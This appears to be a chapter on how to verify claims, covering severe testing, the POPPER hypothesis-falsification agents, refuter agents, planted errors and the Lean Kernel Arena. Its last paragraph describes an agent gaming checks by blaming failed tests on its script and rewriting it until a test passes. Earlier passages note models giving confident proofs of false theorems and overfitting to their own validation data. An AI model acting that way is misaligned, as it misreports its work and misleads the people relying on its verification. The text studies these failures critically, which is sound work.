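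A second check is more useful if it also relies on different assumptions. The later proof of the four-colour theorem followed the same general strategy as Appel and Haken's, so a mistake in the reasoning behind that strategy might have affected both. A proof by a very different method would have added more support. For A-Lab, an X-ray analysis that allowed for disorder was a better second check than another program built around ordered crystals would have been.

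Having a different person check a claim helps because they have different habits and less reason to want the result. It helps less if both people learned from the same textbook, and language models trained on the same text may be an extreme case. Checkers can also lose their independence by communicating with each other. If a referee reads a colleague's favourable report before she starts, her own approval is weaker evidence for the editor.

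People most often overlook the requirement that the second check use its own translation of the claim. Both of the Riemann proof's kernels checked the same formal statement, and running a hundred more would give no further evidence that the statement means what the number theorist thinks it means.

One way to test Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is to derive a result that doesn't mention it. Schoenfeld's bound on the number of primes is such a result, and it follows from the Riemann Hypothesis. If somebody derived the bound in Lean from Alpöge's theorem, the kernel would check the derivation, and the final statement would mention only prime numbers, a logarithm, a square root and an integral. A reader who wanted to use the bound would then no longer have to trust Mathlib's definition, because a mistake in it would probably have made the derivation fail.

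## Falsification: trying to break the claim and the checker

Deriving Schoenfeld's bound from Alpöge's theorem would be an attempt to break Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Karl Popper thought that all science should proceed by such attempts.

### Popper's asymmetry and Mayo's severe tests

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that observations can refute a general claim but can't prove it. Seeing many white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan disproves it. He concluded that scientists should derive predictions from a theory and try to show that those predictions are false. A theory that survives these tests has not yet been refuted, but Popper denied that survival makes it probable.

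Mathematicians can do better, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. But a refutation is often far easier to check than a proof. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without trusting their program.

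How much support a claim gains by surviving a test depends on the test, and a false claim can survive a long search for exceptions. Mathematicians have checked values of x from 2 to beyond 10¹⁸, and in every case the number of primes up to x is smaller than li(x). Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the inequality fails for infinitely many x, and the smallest known failures are near 10³¹⁶.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo built an account of evidence on this point in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A test is *severe* if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false, and Mayo counts only passes on severe tests as evidence. A severe check therefore has a small false-accept rate f. Unlike a Bayesian, Mayo does not consider how probable the claim was before the check. The same standard applies to verifiers, so a clean record supports a verifier only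 if a faulty one would probably have made a visible mistake.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system named POPPER. It tests hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Language-model agents do most of the work:

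1. A design agent states the *null hypothesis*, that the gene does not regulate the protein, and derives a testable consequence from it. For example, the gene's activity should not correlate with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway.
2. A relevance checker scores how strongly the null hypothesis implies this consequence, and POPPER drops the test if the score is too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the consequence holds.
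4. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the e-values of the earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches a threshold, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and counts the original hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

POPPER is named after Karl Popper, but it tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the proposed one. Its method is closer to Mayo's, because a hypothesis passes only if it would probably have failed had it been false.

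An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payout on a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such bets make no money on average, even for a gambler who starts with one pound and stakes everything she has on each new test. Her wealth is then the product of the e-values so far. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20 pounds. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, her average wealth would exceed one pound, which is impossible. So to wrongly reject at most a share α of true null hypotheses, POPPER should reject only when the product of the e-values reaches 1/α.

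For an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. Suppose three tests give e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7. The running product is 4 after the first test and falls to 3.2 after the second, whose result slightly favours the null hypothesis. The third test raises the product to 22.4, so POPPER stops and rejects the null hypothesis.

In the worked example for ZAP70, the numbers fit the conversion e = 1/(2√p). Under this conversion, a p-value of 0.05, the usual standard for significance, gives an e-value of about 2.2, and it takes four such results multiplied together to pass 20. The test requires this much evidence because researchers are free to stop at any time. A researcher who instead runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 23 per cent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

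The first test for ZAP70 looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the product was 0.5. A correlation across tissues, with a p-value of 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The fourth test, on rare variants of the gene, had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for an error rate of 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues list no p-value for the third test. The other three tests alone would give a product of about 61, so POPPER seems to have counted the third as a p-value of 1, which halves the product.

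### POPPER's measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. The first contains 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, taken from published research in six fields. The second contains hypotheses about which genes regulate either of two signalling proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, and comes with 22 tables of biological data. To make false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled columns in the data so that the relationships disappeared. They set a target error rate of 10 per cent and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

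Each cell of the table gives the percentage of false hypotheses that the method validated, followed by the percentage of true hypotheses that it validated.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
| Fisher's test instead of e-values | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
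| ReAct, a general-purpose coding agent | 7.8 / 38.3 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 |

The paper reports that POPPER stayed below the target on every data set, although 10.3 is slightly above it, by much less than the variation between runs. Fisher's test, an older way to combine p-values, did much worse because it assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody stops early when the results look good.

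Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists also tested the interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rates and detection rates were close to POPPER's, and POPPER finished 9.7 times faster. With so few people, the study could have missed a substantial difference in accuracy.

POPPER's results depended heavily on which language model it used. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, it validated 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The formula for combining e-values was the same, so the errors came from the tests that the model designed or ran.

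### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem that limits POPPER's error rate holds only if the null hypothesis implies every consequence that POPPER tests. The worked example probably breaks this condition. Two genes can be active in the same tissues because both function in immune cells, without one regulating the other. A correlation between them is therefore no evidence against the null hypothesis, yet POPPER multiplied its product by more than five when it found one.

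Three authors rated 90 of the proposed tests by hand and judged that the null hypothesis strongly implied the consequence in 77 per cent of them. The relevance checker's figure was 85 per cent. The measured error rates may not reflect all of this problem, because shuffling the columns also removes correlations produced by a common cause.

The theorem also requires each p-value to be valid given everything that influenced the choice of test. POPPER's design agent is therefore given only the names and descriptions of the tables, not their data. But the language model's training must be independent of the data too. The gene tables come from well-known public databases, and the model's training data probably includes papers that report their contents. The model could choose a test whose outcome it partly learned in training. Shuffled data would not reveal this either, because what the model learned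 would come from the unshuffled tables.

A test on biased data can give a small p-value for a false hypothesis, and multiplying several such results makes the mistake look more certain.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem limits only the false-accept rate. If few of the tested hypotheses are true, most of the validated ones may still be false. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest stricter thresholds for anyone who tests many hypotheses. The product would have to reach 2,000 for each hypothesis to keep the chance of any false validation among 100 hypotheses below 5 per cent.

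### Agents that try to refute other agents

*AIGS* (Liu et al., 2024) describes Baby-AIGS, an automated research team in which one agent's sole job is falsification. Other agents propose and run machine-learning experiments. When a result improves, the falsification agent proposes a reason for the improvement, removes the supposed cause and runs the experiment again. If the improvement remains, the proposed reason was wrong. Liu and colleagues tried the system on three tasks and judged its discoveries meaningful but not as good as those of experienced researchers. Removing one part at a time is a severe test only if the effect of each removal is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

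In mathematics, one model can propose a result and another can look for the flaw. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, did this in economic theory, using Claude Opus 4.8 to design incentives against grade inflation and OpenAI's Codex to try to refute its claims. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that the payments in the scheme would balance. Koren also tried a larger team of agents, whose reviewer rejected a plan to reward honest grading. The reward did not depend on what the grader knew, so it could not encourage her to report it. A single model working alone produced the text that looked most finished but was least verified.

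Koren rightly still labels the mathematics in the draft as unverified, because a failed attempt to refute a claim does not certify it. The refuter may have looked in the wrong place or shared the proposer's mistake. Its failure to find an error supports the claim only if it usually finds errors, and one example can't show that. Nobody knows how many false claims the pair missed.

### Research as fuzz testing

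Software testers have long tried to break programs automatically. A *fuzz tester* feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Almost none do, so the tester also records which parts of the code each input reached. It uses this record, known as *coverage*, to choose which inputs to alter further, but coverage does not show that there is a bug, as a crash does.

In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) propose organising automated research in the same way. Most systems use one score both to steer the search and to decide what counts as a discovery. He and colleagues would steer the search with an easily obtained signal of progress, such as whether an experiment rules out an explanation, and base the final decision on separate evidence that the search never optimises.

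Mayo's idea of severity explains why the separation matters. An agent that tries thousands of variations will find one with a high score even if the score reflects no real effect, so a high score is not a severe test. A test on hidden data or a new experiment can be severe. He et al. cite an analysis of agents in machine-learning competitions, which often picked the wrong candidate because they chose the solution that did best on their own validation data. Choosing by the hidden test instead would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

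It is less clear what should serve as the equivalent of coverage. He and colleagues require a signal that takes little computation, tracks real progress and is hard to game. Surprise is an obvious but flawed candidate, because an agent that seeks it can get stuck watching random static on a television. Even in fuzzing, the tool with the most coverage does not always find the most bugs.

In a simulated physics world, an agent that tracked its progress discovered a hidden law that agents optimising a score missed. This is only a demonstration, since somebody already knew the law. He et al. propose controlled tests of whether some signal predicts later success, whether searching with it yields more confirmed discoveries with the same resources, and whether protected evidence reduces false discoveries. They also limit the analogy with fuzz testing to problems people have already stated, because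 a fuzz tester never has to decide what would count as a bug in science.

### Planting errors to test a verifier

One can test whether a verifier notices mistakes by deliberately giving it some. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed a similar check for a program's test suite, which is to make small changes to the code and see whether the suite fails.

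Suppose a verifier receives n artefacts known to be wrong and passes none of them. If its false-accept rate is f and the artefacts are independent, it had a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ of doing so. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 planted errors and no passes, f is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A single pass would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The 95 per cent does not mean that f has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. It means that a verifier with f at 1 per cent or more would have let at least one error through about 95 per cent of the time, so the 300 artefacts were a severe test of it.

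The limit applies only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 90 per cent of the wrong proofs a judge receives contain arithmetic slips, which it always catches, and 10 per cent have quantifiers in the wrong order, which it never catches. If someone plants 300 arithmetic slips, the judge will catch them all, and the rule of three will put f below 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. DeMillo and his colleagues hoped that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors would also catch most complicated ones. That may hold for careless mistakes, but there is much less reason to expect it of errors that a search has selected because they pass.

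A false statement makes a good planted error because a model may try to prove it instead of rejecting it. Koren cites BrokenMath, a benchmark of theorems altered to make them false. The strongest model tested gave a confident proof of the false statement about 29 per cent of the time. BrokenMath tests models as provers, but its false statements and the models' false proofs could also be used to test a learned judge.

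Anyone who tests a checker by planting errors must also make sure that they are errors. A random change to a program may leave the program correct, in which case a test suite should pass it.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena gives each proof checker 97 deliberately invalid proofs, which it should reject, and 150 valid proofs, which it should accept. In late November 2026, 15 of the 36 checkers rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel was one of them, and it also accepted all 150 valid proofs.

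Both sets are necessary. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* shows results for dummy programs that accept, reject or decline every proof without checking it. Always rejecting gives the right answer on every invalid proof. The program that always declines never accepts an invalid proof, and the arena does not count a declined test as a mistake. Another 12 of the 36 entries accepted no invalid proof but declined to judge some. The checker written in TeX declined 17 of the 97, yet it would rank level with the official kernel if only wrong acceptances were counted.

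A checker can also reject a proof for the wrong reason. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena records every failure of nanoda as a rejection. Nanoda has a perfect score on the invalid proofs, but the score alone can't show whether it found the planted error each time or sometimes crashed.

Some of the planted errors are copies of real ones. Before it was repaired, nanoda accepted one that leads to a contradiction. Another, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline*, is there to catch the return of a fault in the official kernel.

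Even if the 97 proofs were a random sample, the rule of three would only put f below about 3 per cent for a checker that rejected them all, which is a poor guarantee for a kernel. The arena is more useful for refuting claims about checkers than for confirming them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* includes the author's description of that checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs.

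The tests are also free to download, which helps developers and may partly explain why the field grew so fast from the five separate checkers that Joachim Breitner listed in February in a post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). But the tests become less severe for a checker that a developer has repaired until it passes them, because it would then pass even if it had other faults. The advice from He and colleagues to keep some evidence away from the search therefore applies here too. A second, secret set of invalid proofs would be a better test of a finished checker.

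In September 2026 two Lean and formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result would pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

### Finding the fault when a test fails

Refutation is less simple than Popper's black swan makes it look. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to all our beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

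In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he told them to look. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he again blamed an unknown planet, but this time there was none, and the error was in Newton's theory. In 2011 physicists measured particles that seemed to travel faster than light, mostly because a cable was badly connected.

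When a machine's check fails, the claim may be false, the artefact may not express it properly, or the verifier may be wrong. A formal proof can also fail because it is a bad proof of a true theorem, so rejecting the proof does not refute the theorem.

Lean4Lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, but it also rejects seven valid ones. One of these is a 1.5-gigabyte file named "navier-stokes-euler". Of the other checker entries, 27 accept the file and eight decline it or run out of time, so the fault is probably in Lean4Lean. Someone who used only Lean4Lean might conclude that the proof is faulty.

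A pipeline can often locate the fault by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a Python script tests the claim that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes, and reports that 4 is an exception.

| What the pipeline changes | What a pass would suggest | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same script with another version of Python | The first version of Python was faulty | 4 is still an exception |
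| Have someone write a new script from the claim alone | The first script was faulty | No exceptions |
| Check the reported exception by hand | The claim survives this test | 4 = 2 + 2 |

The first script's list of primes began at 3, so the fault was in the artefact. If the new script had also reported an exception and a person had confirmed it by hand, the claim would have been false. For a theorem, the equivalent of the last step is to look for a counterexample or try to prove the opposite.

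Before attributing a failure to anything else, the pipeline should test the verifier on two controls similar to the artefact that failed, one correct and one wrong. Mayo gives the example of a traveller who comes home to find that several scales all show she has gained weight since she left. If the same scales show no change in the weight of a book, she can't reasonably blame the scales.

Huang and colleagues had a language model sort 128 of POPPER's failures by cause, then checked 30 of its answers by hand and found 93.3 per cent of them correct. In 35.9 per cent of the failures, POPPER had misinterpreted a p-value. In 28.1 per cent it had chosen ineffective tests, and in 17.2 per cent the null hypothesis did not imply the consequence that POPPER tested. Only 8.6 per cent involved a coding error or similar mistake in implementing a test. They could confidently attribute the failures to POPPER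 because they knew which hypotheses were true, which nobody knows in new research.

He and his colleagues add a practical reason to keep the parts of a pipeline separate. An automated search can fail because its progress signal is uninformative, because it searched the wrong region or because the final check was wrong. If a single score measures progress, guides the search and serves as the final check, developers can't tell which of these failed, and the only apparent remedy is to retrain the judge.

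An agent can also misuse the Duhem–Quine problem to protect its claim, by attributing every failed test to the script and rewriting the script until a test passes. Popper thought that scientists should decide in advance which results would count against a theory. They could still blame something else, as long as the new explanation could itself be refuted. Le Verrier's explanation met this condition because astronomers could have pointed a telescope at the place he named and seen nothing. Similarly, a pipeline that attributes a failure to the script should have to identify the faulty line and show that correcting it changes the result for 4 without changing any result that was already correct.
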